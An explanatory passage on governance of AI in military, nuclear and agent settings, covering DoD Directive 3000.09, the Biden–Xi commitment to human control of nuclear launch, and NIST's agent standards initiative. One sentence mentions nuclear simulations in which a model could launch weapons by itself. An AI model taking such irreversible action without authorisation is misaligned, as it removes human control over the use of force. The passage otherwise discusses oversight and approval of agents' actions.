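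The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment or require a person to approve every strike, so an operator may activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. Because the directive covers weapons, it doesn't settle how far a commander may rely on an agent that only recommends targets.

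In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which rules out letting a model launch by itself, as it could in the nuclear simulations. But the commitment isn't a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't address how much AI may shape the information a leader sees. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a model's assessment would have formal control, but could be in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only a command and an "allow" button.

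In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are voluntary for most companies, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. A concept paper from the same month discusses how organisations could identify their agents, control what each is authorised to do and trace its actions back to a person. These documents invite comments and impose no duties, leaving each company to decide which tool calls need approval and whether a model may give it.
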